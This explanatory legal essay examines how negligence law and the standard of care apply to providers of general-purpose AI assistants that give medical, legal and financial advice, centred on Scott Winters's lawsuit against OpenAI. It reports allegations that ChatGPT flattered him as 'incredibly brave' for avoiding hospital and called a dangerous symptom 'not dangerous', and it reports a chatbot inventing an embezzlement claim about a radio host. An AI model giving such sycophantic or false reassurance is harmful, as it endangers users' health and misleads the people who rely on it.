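# The standard of care for general-purpose AI that gives medical, legal and financial advice

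## Negligence and the standard of care, explained through one lawsuit

The standard of care is the level of care that negligence law requires of a defendant. A driver must take the care a reasonable driver would, and a surgeon the care a competent surgeon would. Courts have had generations to work out what that means for drivers and surgeons, but far less time for companies whose AI chatbots answer questions about illness, law or money. Some users who acted on such answers, or their families, now claim that the advice injured or killed someone, and courts will have to decide how much care the companies owed.

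The chatbots in question are general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT, run by the American company OpenAI, is typical. It answers questions on any subject, and nobody designed or approved it for the work of one profession. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare every week, and more than 40 million people do so every day. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* gives a weekly figure of over 230 million for the wider category of health and wellness. These are the company's own counts for a single product, and they exclude legal and financial questions.

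### What Scott Winters alleges

On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). The account below is his side, which no court has tested, and comes from Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, the document that opened the case.

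Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o. He had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 he was diagnosed with a bacterial overgrowth in the gut and chronic prostatitis. His health questions were general at first. When he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025 he was asking about prostate test results, and ChatGPT interpreted them and offered to help with a treatment plan. In March it produced a dosing schedule for two supplements. His lawyers, who have charted the conversations, allege that the reminders to see a professional dwindled as he used the chatbot more.

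On 8 June 2025 Winters had to abandon a sermon because of a dizzy spell. Emergency staff examined him and told him that he appeared stable. At home he described the episode to ChatGPT, which over the following exchanges attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that regulate heart rate and blood pressure, and gave him a recovery plan. Two days later he was too dizzy to stand. He sent ChatGPT a photograph of the floor between him and his recliner, and it gave him directions for getting back into the chair. In those weeks it advised him to remain "recliner-bound" and told him that he need not regard the condition as serious until he had had eight to ten more episodes. When Winters wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". Many of its answers used the language of his faith.

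Hours before his collapse, Winters told ChatGPT that his groin was tender. It replied that this was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" and "not something dangerous". On the morning of 13 July he called an ambulance with chest pain and shortness of breath, and the hospital found a massive pulmonary embolism, with blood clots lodged in both lungs. The lawyers allege that his doctors concluded lack of movement had caused it. One of the doctors noted that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

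In OpenAI's brief public reply, spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026). He added that attributing someone's medical decisions entirely to a chatbot is an oversimplification. That same week, OpenAI began offering American adults a feature that connects their medical records to ChatGPT. Winters had asked the court to halt the feature until independent auditors had checked its safety.

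The case was probably not the first of its kind, although The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* repeated a claim that no earlier suit had tried to make a general-purpose chatbot's owner liable for bad medical advice. Two months earlier, the mother of a student who died of an overdose had sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT told him about combining drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Other suits have followed Winters, including one filed in October 2026 by the parents of a woman with epilepsy over a ChatGPT schedule for tapering her seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

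The court has since added Winters's case to a group of claims against OpenAI that one judge manages together, the law firm ArentFox Schiff reports in *AI in Health Care* (2026). California allows this for separate suits that raise common questions, and an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) had already grouped several earlier claims. Published reports up to early November 2026 mention no ruling on his claims.

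### The four elements of negligence

Winters makes eight claims. Two rest on strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, and another relies on California's medical licensing laws. The central claims are for ordinary negligence, in careless design and failure to warn. To win on those, he must prove each of duty, breach, causation and damage.

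Duty is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or class of people. Winters's lawyers say that OpenAI owed this duty to every foreseeable user of GPT-4o. In another suit, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is easier to make about a stranger whom a user shot than about the user who was reading the answers.

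Breach means conduct below the standard of care. Here the lawyers allege that OpenAI hurried GPT-4o to market over the objections of its safety staff, that it designed the model to hold users' attention, and that a reasonable company would have built in hard stops for medical conversations. They also rely on published tests in which a later OpenAI health product missed emergencies.

The third element, causation, may be difficult for both sides to argue. In California the breach must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm. Winters's doctors thought a series of smaller clots might have caused the dizziness in June. If they were right, the first clots could have formed before ChatGPT advised him to stay in the recliner, in which case the advice to keep still did not start the illness. But a hospital might then have found those clots in June, and the answers that mattered most would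 be the ones that reassured him enough that he did not go. OpenAI can reply that the emergency staff who examined him on 8 June did not send him to hospital either, and that relatives and members of his church were urging him to see a doctor. A court could accept some of this and still find for Winters, because a harm can have several causes. California also lets a jury reduce the damages by the share of fault it assigns to the claimant.

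Damage is the simplest of the four elements in this case. Winters alleges that he had a near-fatal illness, stayed in inpatient rehabilitation, and lost his job and his home.

OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not a doctor does not by itself defeat any of these elements. OpenAI could use it to argue that no medical duty arose, that nobody should have relied on the answers, or that it had warned its users. For the last argument, the wording on the screen will matter. The lawyers say the only warning label read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info."

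### The reasonable person and the customs of an industry

Whether OpenAI breached a duty depends on what a reasonable person in its position would have done. This test is objective, and lawyers usually trace it to an 1837 English case, *Vaughan v Menlove*. Menlove stacked hay near the edge of his land. Neighbours warned him for weeks that the stack might catch fire by itself, but he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire, and the fire destroyed Vaughan's cottages. Menlove's lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, and that he should not have to pay for the misfortune of not being highly intelligent. The judges reasoned that a standard based on each person's judgement would vary as much as the length of each person's foot, so they held Menlove to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

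Good intentions are therefore not a defense for an AI company. Even if OpenAI's staff sincerely believed that GPT-4o was safe for health questions, a court would still have to decide whether a reasonable company would have believed it, given what OpenAI knew or should have known at the time. Winters's lawyers therefore stress OpenAI's August 2024 report on GPT-4o's abilities and risks, published before his health conversations became personal. In it, the company acknowledged a need for more research on emotional overreliance and on the model's effects in health and medicine. The lawyers measure OpenAI against a "reasonably prudent technology company", although a court might choose another comparison.

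A company in this position can be found negligent even if it shows that it did what its competitors do. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, while other tugs on the route had picked up the storm forecast and taken shelter. Most owners did not yet supply radios, so the defendants could say with some justification that they had followed the custom of the trade. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that an entire trade may have been too slow to adopt a new and available device, and that courts have the final say.

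Medical disclaimers are a good modern test of that rule. *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon, Petrie-Flom Center, April 2026) cites a finding that the share of AI responses with a medical disclaimer fell from 26 percent in 2022 to under 1 percent in 2025. If leaving disclaimers out has become the custom, a provider can offer that custom as evidence that it behaved reasonably, but a jury can still find that the whole industry fell short of the standard of care. Winters's lawyers make a similar argument to the one about the radios. They say OpenAI already had software that refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics and ended the conversation, so it could have done the same in a medical emergency. The comparison is weakened by the fact that recognising a request for lyrics is probably much easier than recognising a pulmonary embolism from a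 patient's description of groin symptoms.

Courts have traditionally given custom more weight when the defendant is a doctor, relying heavily on the medical profession's accepted practice to decide what care the doctor owes. The weight of custom in a case against an AI assistant's provider therefore depends largely on whether courts treat the provider like a tug owner or like a physician.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution

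Fifteen years after *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand put the idea of reasonable care into algebra. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand named three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P) and the size of the loss if the accident happens (L). Leaving the precaution out is careless if

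B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the cost of a safeguard is compared with how much it lowers the expected loss.

The same reasoning can be applied to an assistant, using invented numbers. Suppose a provider handles 200 million health conversations a year, one in ten million leads to an injury, and the average injury costs $2 million. The provider can then expect 20 injuries a year, costing $40 million. A safeguard that halves the injuries would prevent 10 of them and save $20 million a year, or ten cents per conversation. If the safeguard costs less than $20 million a year, the provider is careless to leave it out. If it costs more, the provider may reasonably do without it, even though 10 more people will be injured each year.

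The burden includes the help users lose as well as engineers' salaries. Suppose the safeguard also cuts off one harmless conversation in every hundred, and each interruption costs the user five dollars' worth of help. Two million interruptions then cost 10 million dollars, and the safeguard is worth having only if building and running it costs less than the remaining 10 million. Winters has asked for hard-coded refusals of all diagnosis and treatment questions, according to ArentFox Schiff. Under Hand's reasoning, that remedy is much harder to justify than a safeguard that reacts only to signs of an emergency, because it would deny help to every user with a harmless question about diagnosis or treatment.

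The case for the safeguard, however, gets stronger with scale. The example assumes 200 million conversations, far fewer than the real number. If each of the 230 million people in OpenAI's weekly count had one health conversation a week, the total would be about 12 billion a year, and at the same invented rates the safeguard would be worth about $1.2 billion. The cost of interrupted conversations grows with traffic, but a company pays for most of the design and testing only once. A very large provider will therefore find it hard to argue that careful testing was too expensive.

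Nobody outside the company can easily estimate P, because a claimant has only their own conversations, while the provider has records of all of them. ArentFox Schiff expects claimants to demand safety testing documents and advises developers to prepare for that.

Courts seldom do the arithmetic, and many lawyers dislike putting a price on a life, but the reasoning is part of everyday law. Under California's standard jury instruction on negligent design, jurors balance the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of avoiding it. English judges weigh similar factors without the formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club was not negligent when a ball struck a woman in the road outside, because balls had left the ground only a handful of times in some thirty years.

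### No standard yet for a reasonable AI system

All of these rules are general, and a court still has to apply them to an assistant. In their April article Etkin and Joralemon observed that no court had yet articulated a standard for a reasonable AI system. They were writing about American law, and as far as published reports show, the observation still held there in the autumn of 2026. (A Chinese court has set out a provider's duty of care under its own law.)

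The American rulings so far deal with other points. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot, the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and let a product liability claim continue. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that a parallel case in state court did not justify dismissing a suit over a murder-suicide, as The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Neither judge had to say how a careful assistant would have answered.

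Courts will have more chances to rule on reasonable care. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted thirteen new complaints against the company in two days of October. Eight came from state attorneys general, whose examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Those eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, so they could end without a ruling on reasonable care. The private negligence claims are more likely to produce one. If Winters's case went to a jury today, the jurors would hear that OpenAI had to be as careful as a reasonably careful company in its position, but they would have no earlier American decision on what such a company does when a user describes a dizzy spell.

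## Whether a provider owes its users a duty of care, and whether negligence is the right law

A jury will consider how careful OpenAI was only if the court finds that the company owed Scott Winters a duty of care and that liability for a harmful answer depends on fault. Both findings depend largely on how the court classifies the answer. A lawyer can present it as published information (like a page in a book), as advice that forms part of a service, or as the output of a product. A publisher usually has no duty to check what it prints. A company that gives advice often has to take reasonable care over it, and the maker of a defective product may have to pay even if it was careful.

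American claimants with a physical injury have a fairly strong argument that the provider owed them a duty of care, because negligence law covers any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injuring other people. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan describes negligence as the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages.) To escape the duty altogether, a provider needs an exception, and the most promising one comes from the law on liability for the contents of books.

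### Published information and the mushroom guide

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which of the mushrooms they had picked were safe to eat. Both fell critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, alleging that the book was misleading about how to identify the deadliest species. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied California law and ruled for the publisher on every claim.

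The strict liability claim failed because the judges reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product, even if its paper and print may be. They added that people might stop sharing knowledge if they had to pay for the consequences without being at fault. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of its books. Putnam had bought finished copies of this one from a British publisher and had not written or edited it. The claimants argued that Putnam should at least have printed a warning. The judges answered that a publisher could not know what to warn about without checking the text, and they had already ruled that it had no duty to do that.

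Putnam sold a text that two other people had written, whereas an AI provider trains the model itself, decides how it should handle health questions, and can quickly change its behaviour. The judges also accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to check. They cited a case in which a California court had held *Good Housekeeping* magazine liable for a defective product it had examined and given its seal of approval. A provider that advertises how thoroughly doctors have tested its assistant may look more like the magazine than like Putnam.

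An assistant's answers are also specific to the user. The encyclopedia gave every reader the same descriptions, and the two foragers had to match them to the mushrooms they had picked. Nobody at Putnam knew what was in their basket. When someone describes their symptoms to an assistant, the assistant does the matching. ChatGPT had months of Winters's test results and symptoms to draw on when it told him that his tender groin was not dangerous.

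The provider still has a respectable argument against a duty of care. No employee reads an answer before the user does, and the judges' fear of restricting useful information applies at least as strongly to an assistant that millions of people consult. But a provider can test how a model behaves without reading each answer, so the argument seems to bear more on how much care is reasonable than on whether a duty exists. Part of the 1991 opinion also helps claimants. The judges compared aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, to a compass, and added that software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed might belong in the same category. That remark is not binding, because the judges did not need to decide the point.

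### Advice as part of a service

English law has recognised a duty to take care over advice since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency had its bank ask another bank whether one of the agency's clients was financially sound. The reply was favourable, but the client went into liquidation and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that a person who gives information can owe a duty of care without a contract if they take on responsibility for the information and the other person reasonably relies on it. The agency's claim still failed because the other bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

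OpenAI's on-screen label was weaker than the bank's wording because it warned of errors without disclaiming responsibility for them. Even a stronger disclaimer would give a provider little protection in an English injury case, because Parliament has barred businesses since 1977 from using a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence. It might give more protection in a case about financial loss, such as one over a pension.

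American courts often take their rules on advice from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. Under Section 311, anyone who negligently gives false information is liable if another person acts in reasonable reliance on it and someone is physically harmed as a result. A person can be negligent by failing to check the information or by communicating it carelessly. The rule does not require a professional adviser or a fee, so it fits Winters's complaint well.

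Section 552 deals with financial loss and is much narrower. The supplier must have given the information in the course of a business, or in a transaction in which it had a financial interest. The information must also have been meant to guide other people in their business transactions, and the supplier is liable only to a limited group. A shop owner who asks an assistant about sales tax might qualify, but someone who asks about dividing a house in a divorce probably would not. This and other limits on recovery for purely financial loss make claims over legal and financial answers harder to win than claims over medical answers.

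Under section 323, someone who undertakes a service, even for free, must perform it with reasonable care if he should recognise that another person's safety depends on it. He is liable for physical harm if his carelessness increased the risk or if the other person relied on him. ChatGPT's list of possible causes of a numb thigh in October 2024 was hardly an undertaking to look after Winters. The dosing schedule, the recovery plan and the weeks of instructions to stay in the recliner look far more like one. OpenAI can reply that it undertook only to run a general text tool, and that none of its staff knew Winters was ill.

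The best-known decision about a chatbot's bad advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal member found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable, since a customer has no reason to think one part of a company's website more trustworthy than another, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

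Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". A similar argument is no longer available in California, where, as Ramakrishnan notes, a statute has since barred defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. In a message to other academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The facts were also unusually easy, because the chatbot misdescribed Air Canada's own refund policy, on which Air Canada was the most authoritative source. OpenAI has no comparable authority on a medical subject such as blood clots.

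Jasper Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, points out that the tribunal member cited no authority for the duty of care. He thinks English courts would nonetheless recognise one, but would find it harder to decide which risks the provider has to guard against. He thinks the answer depends heavily on what the provider has said its chatbot can do. If a company markets an "intelligent assistant", a court might expect the help that a human secretary could give. A secretary cannot diagnose an embolism, but would probably tell an employer who was too dizzy to stand to call a doctor. Wong expects judges to hold that a general disclaimer does not remove the duty, and that a user cannot enlarge it by tricking the chatbot into posing as a doctor.

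Whether an assistant is described as a service or a product also decides whether fault matters. The Hangzhou Internet Court in China has treated an assistant's answers as a service and required proof of fault. The law is less settled where a claimant argues that the assistant is a product.

### The assistant as a product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the American decision claimants cite most on this point. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long exchanges with a character on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. The company argued that its app was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. It also argued that the app was a service, according to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

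On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, allowed the product claims to proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reports that she treated the app as a product for these claims so long as the defect arises from the app's design and not from ideas or expressions within it. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so she did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard the case or an appeal court had reviewed the ruling. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has yet clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

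Conway's distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply to advice. A missing age check is clearly a design choice, while a false statement that a symptom is harmless looks like an idea. But Winters's lawyers object to the lack of a hard stop in medical conversations and to the features that held his attention, and they can argue that each bad answer resulted from those design choices. OpenAI can argue that the same complaints are objections to what ChatGPT told him. A court could ask whether a different design would have prevented the harm without forbidding the assistant to discuss the subject. A safeguard that responds to emergency symptoms would pass that test, but a requirement that the assistant never be wrong about dysautonomia would not.

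Calling the assistant a product would not remove every question about reasonable conduct. In California, a jury can find a design defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits. The second test resembles Learned Hand's comparison of the burden of precautions with the expected loss, but once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Care is irrelevant only for a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from the maker's design, such as a cracked bottle. Maarten Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. If courts agreed, a provider whose model had learned a wrong dose from bad data could be liable however careful the provider had been.

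The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it online. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a user who overpays tax because of an assistant's advice cannot use it to recover the money.

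The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, but its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of "product". In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *VI v Krone* that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. National courts will have to decide whether an assistant's wrong answer is a software defect or merely inaccurate information. The first view seems stronger, because the software composes the answer, whereas an e-reader only displays a text that somebody has already written.

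American providers have two further defences, both unsettled. Character Technologies relied on a long line of cases in which courts dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech on First Amendment grounds, as AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output, according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. The free-speech organisation FIRE criticised her analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, but no higher court will review it because the case settled. The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of information provided by others. It suits a forum that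 hosts users' posts much better than an assistant that writes its own answers, and no reported ruling appears to have settled whether it covers such assistants.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English judges have said even less about AI harms. The fullest guide is a 130-page legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. The final version appeared on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). It does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that they will find it persuasive. The Taskforce sees no conceptual reason why negligence cannot apply to AI failures, but it found no sign that an English court had yet applied it to one, according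 to the Law Gazette.

The Taskforce treats the duty of care differently depending on a company's place in the supply chain. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of software that helps radiologists read scans. The software's developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

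That may not help OpenAI, which can hardly call health questions unforeseeable when it publishes weekly counts of them. OpenAI also both develops the model and offers the finished application, ChatGPT, to the public. The Taskforce adds that a company may be more likely to have taken on a duty if it has issued updates to deal with known risks, as providers of assistants regularly do. A&O Shearman concedes that this might seem to punish helpful updates, but expects companies to be more afraid of being judged careless for not updating.

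Claims over false statements look harder to win. The Taskforce doubts that a developer is "making a statement" to users when a chatbot answers them. A business is more likely to be responsible if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, as Air Canada did. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a company is probably not responsible for the accuracy of text that it passes on as AI-generated if it has no knowledge or belief about the content. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf. An English user in Winters's position would therefore do better to sue over careless design and testing than over a misstatement.

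That user would also have to prove fault, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the British law on defective products, generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot. The Law Commission plans to review how the Act treats pure software. The final statement, unlike the draft, discusses contributory negligence, under which a court reduces damages because the claimant was partly to blame. Enyo Law reads the statement as suggesting that courts would blame a private user less readily than a business.

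Some British politicians think existing law leaves too much to the companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that powerful developers are far too free to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists liability and redress among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI.

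### Whether liability should depend on fault

Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence should govern AI. Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), proposes replacing it with enterprise liability for physical injuries, including those from medical AI. Companies would pay for every such injury arising from the use of their systems, regardless of fault. A federal statute modelled on workers' compensation would set the amounts, and injured people would lose the right to sue under state law.

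Logue sets three conditions for such a scheme:

- The company can reduce the harm more cheaply than anyone else who would respond to a financial incentive.
- Consumers do not respond to such incentives, because they misjudge risks and their health insurers do not charge them more for using a risky AI product.
- The risk that remains is insurable, which means that it strikes people separately and not all at once.

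He thinks physical harm meets all three. Financial advice fails the last, because a falling market hurts all investors at once, and an adviser who had done nothing wrong would have to cover all their losses. He would therefore keep the existing law for financial and legal AI, with a heightened duty of care and a duty of loyalty to the client, and with strict liability only for failures to carry out a task properly.

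The third condition is open to doubt. One faulty model can give the same bad answer to everybody who describes the same symptoms, so injuries from an assistant may be more closely linked than injuries from individual doctors. Legal advice does not fit neatly either, since a tenant who misses a court deadline because of a wrong answer has not suffered a market loss. Paying for every injury that arises from use would also be difficult in practice, because many people who ask about their health are already ill, and somebody would still have to separate the harm the answer caused from the harm the illness would have caused anyway.

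Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications. General-purpose models do many different jobs in many different forms, and he argues that the general duty to take reasonable care adapts to this variety more easily than the stricter kinds of liability, which developed around narrower activities. He also argues that models bring large benefits for which the developer is never paid, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm might withhold a useful model.

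He and Logue disagree mainly over this second argument, and the invented provider used earlier to illustrate Hand's formula shows why. Negligence and enterprise liability both give the provider a reason to install the safeguard if it costs less than the injuries it prevents. The 10 injuries a year that the safeguard does not prevent still cost $20 million, or ten cents per conversation. The injured users bear that cost under negligence, because the provider took reasonable care, but the provider bears it under enterprise liability. If a conversation is worth a dollar to the user but earns the provider only five cents, a provider that bears the cost loses money on every health question and may stop answering them. Logue wants companies to include this cover in the price, which a subscription service could do, but a free assistant has no price to include it in.

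Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law seldom imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a badly built AI sales agent might have no claim against anyone. He would extend the duty to cover AI behaviour that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, or that breaks clear safety expectations. A mistake about tax is not fraud, so most users who get bad financial advice would have to rely on the part of his proposal about safety expectations.

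Ramakrishnan is also concerned about how plaintiffs can prove carelessness. Where a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from the behaviour alone. This might not help Winters, because a careful doctor could also miss an embolism in a patient complaining of groin tenderness. Winters would probably still need evidence of how OpenAI tested the model. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks, so he wants regulation in advance.

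Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), reject a single regime for all AI, arguing that treating it all as a product, as a service, or as immune under something like Section 230 will usually prove unworkable. They think courts should choose among negligence, product liability and strict liability according to the setting and the type of harm, with legislation where necessary. They do not consider the opacity of AI systems a decisive obstacle, because a court can judge a company's conduct or a product's design without knowing why the model produced a particular output. Zachary Henderson, in *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), also stresses how much AI activities differ. He argues on that basis against across-the-board strict liability and prefers to rely mainly on existing negligence and product rules.

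Sorting cases by setting is awkward for a general-purpose assistant, since a single conversation can move from a tax refund to chest pain. It is easier to sort them by harm, because the parties know by the time of a lawsuit whether the claimant lost money or was injured. Claimants do not have to wait for scholars to agree, and Winters has pleaded both strict product liability and negligence. The negligence claims are safer because they do not depend on a California court accepting that ChatGPT is a product.

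## Judging the company's conduct or judging the answer

Scott Winters's lawyers make two complaints that are easy to confuse. They say that OpenAI was careless in designing, testing and releasing GPT-4o, and that GPT-4o gave Winters dangerous advice when it told him, hours before his collapse, that his tender groin was nothing to worry about. A court could accept either complaint and reject the other. People at OpenAI decided how to design and test the model, mostly long before Winters asked about his groin, but nobody there wrote the answer he received or read it before he did.

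When a human adviser gives bad advice, a complaint about the advice is also a complaint about the adviser's conduct. If a doctor tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday, a court asks whether a competent doctor would have said that. An AI assistant's answer is further removed from anything a person did, so a court has to choose between asking whether the company took reasonable care over its assistant and asking whether a careful adviser would have given that answer.

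### One dangerous answer in a million

An exemplary company might have doctors test its assistant for a year before release, fix the faults they find, warn users clearly and monitor conversations for mistakes. The assistant might still give one dangerous answer in every million health conversations. A user with chest pain who gets one of those answers might stay at home and have a heart attack that a hospital could have prevented.

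The user loses if the court judges the company's conduct, because the company took reasonable care, but wins if the court judges the answer, because no careful adviser would have told him to stay at home. The company's good record would then be no defence, just as a surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient cannot defend himself by pointing to the thousands of operations that went well. Even at a rate of one in a million, the assistant would give about 12,000 dangerous answers a year across 12 billion health conversations.

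A reckless company might ignore its safety staff, test nothing, and by luck release an assistant that answers well. As long as nobody is hurt, nobody can sue it for negligence. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, compares this to a driver who runs a red light without injuring anyone and may get a ticket but faces no negligence claim. If the assistant recommends the usual dose of a common painkiller and a user has a rare allergic reaction, a court that judges answers would find no breach, because the answer was careful. A court that judges conduct would find the company careless, but the user would probably still lose, because a well-tested assistant would have recommended the same dose. Under either approach, only a regulator could do much about the company.

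The choice of test matters again if the reckless company's assistant makes a rare dangerous mistake. The company is in the same position as the exemplary one if it is judged by the answer. Under a test of conduct, it is liable only if the user can show that proper testing would probably have caught the mistake, which requires the company's internal documents and an expert on AI development. The user needs the transcript and a doctor to show that the answer was careless.

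Juries may not keep the two tests apart. Kneer points out in *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* that in American law, whether someone acted reasonably does not depend on results outside their control. In his experiments, however, the outcome affected mock jurors' judgements of reasonableness. He concludes that the ordinary idea of reasonableness, unlike the legal one, takes results into account, and he does not regard this as a bias. The exemplary company could therefore lose before a jury that had heard about the heart attack, even if the judge had told the jurors to consider only the company's conduct.

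### What a reasonable company would have done

Winters's negligence claims are mostly about conduct. The complaint that Tech Justice Law filed for him alleges that a reasonable company would have given GPT-4o consistent safety specifications and tested it comprehensively before release. It also alleges that a "reasonably prudent technology company" would have clearly restricted the use of GPT-4o for medical advice, prominently disclosed its inaccuracy and the risks of following wrong advice, and explicitly warned users not to substitute it for professional care. On this theory, the jury has to judge the precautions, and Winters's transcripts are evidence of what happened without them. His separate claim under California's medical licensing laws is closer to a claim about the answers, because it treats them as unlicensed medical practice.

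A plaintiff needs evidence to support an allegation about what a reasonable company would have done. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate, lacked such evidence when he sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within 90 minutes that this was false. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

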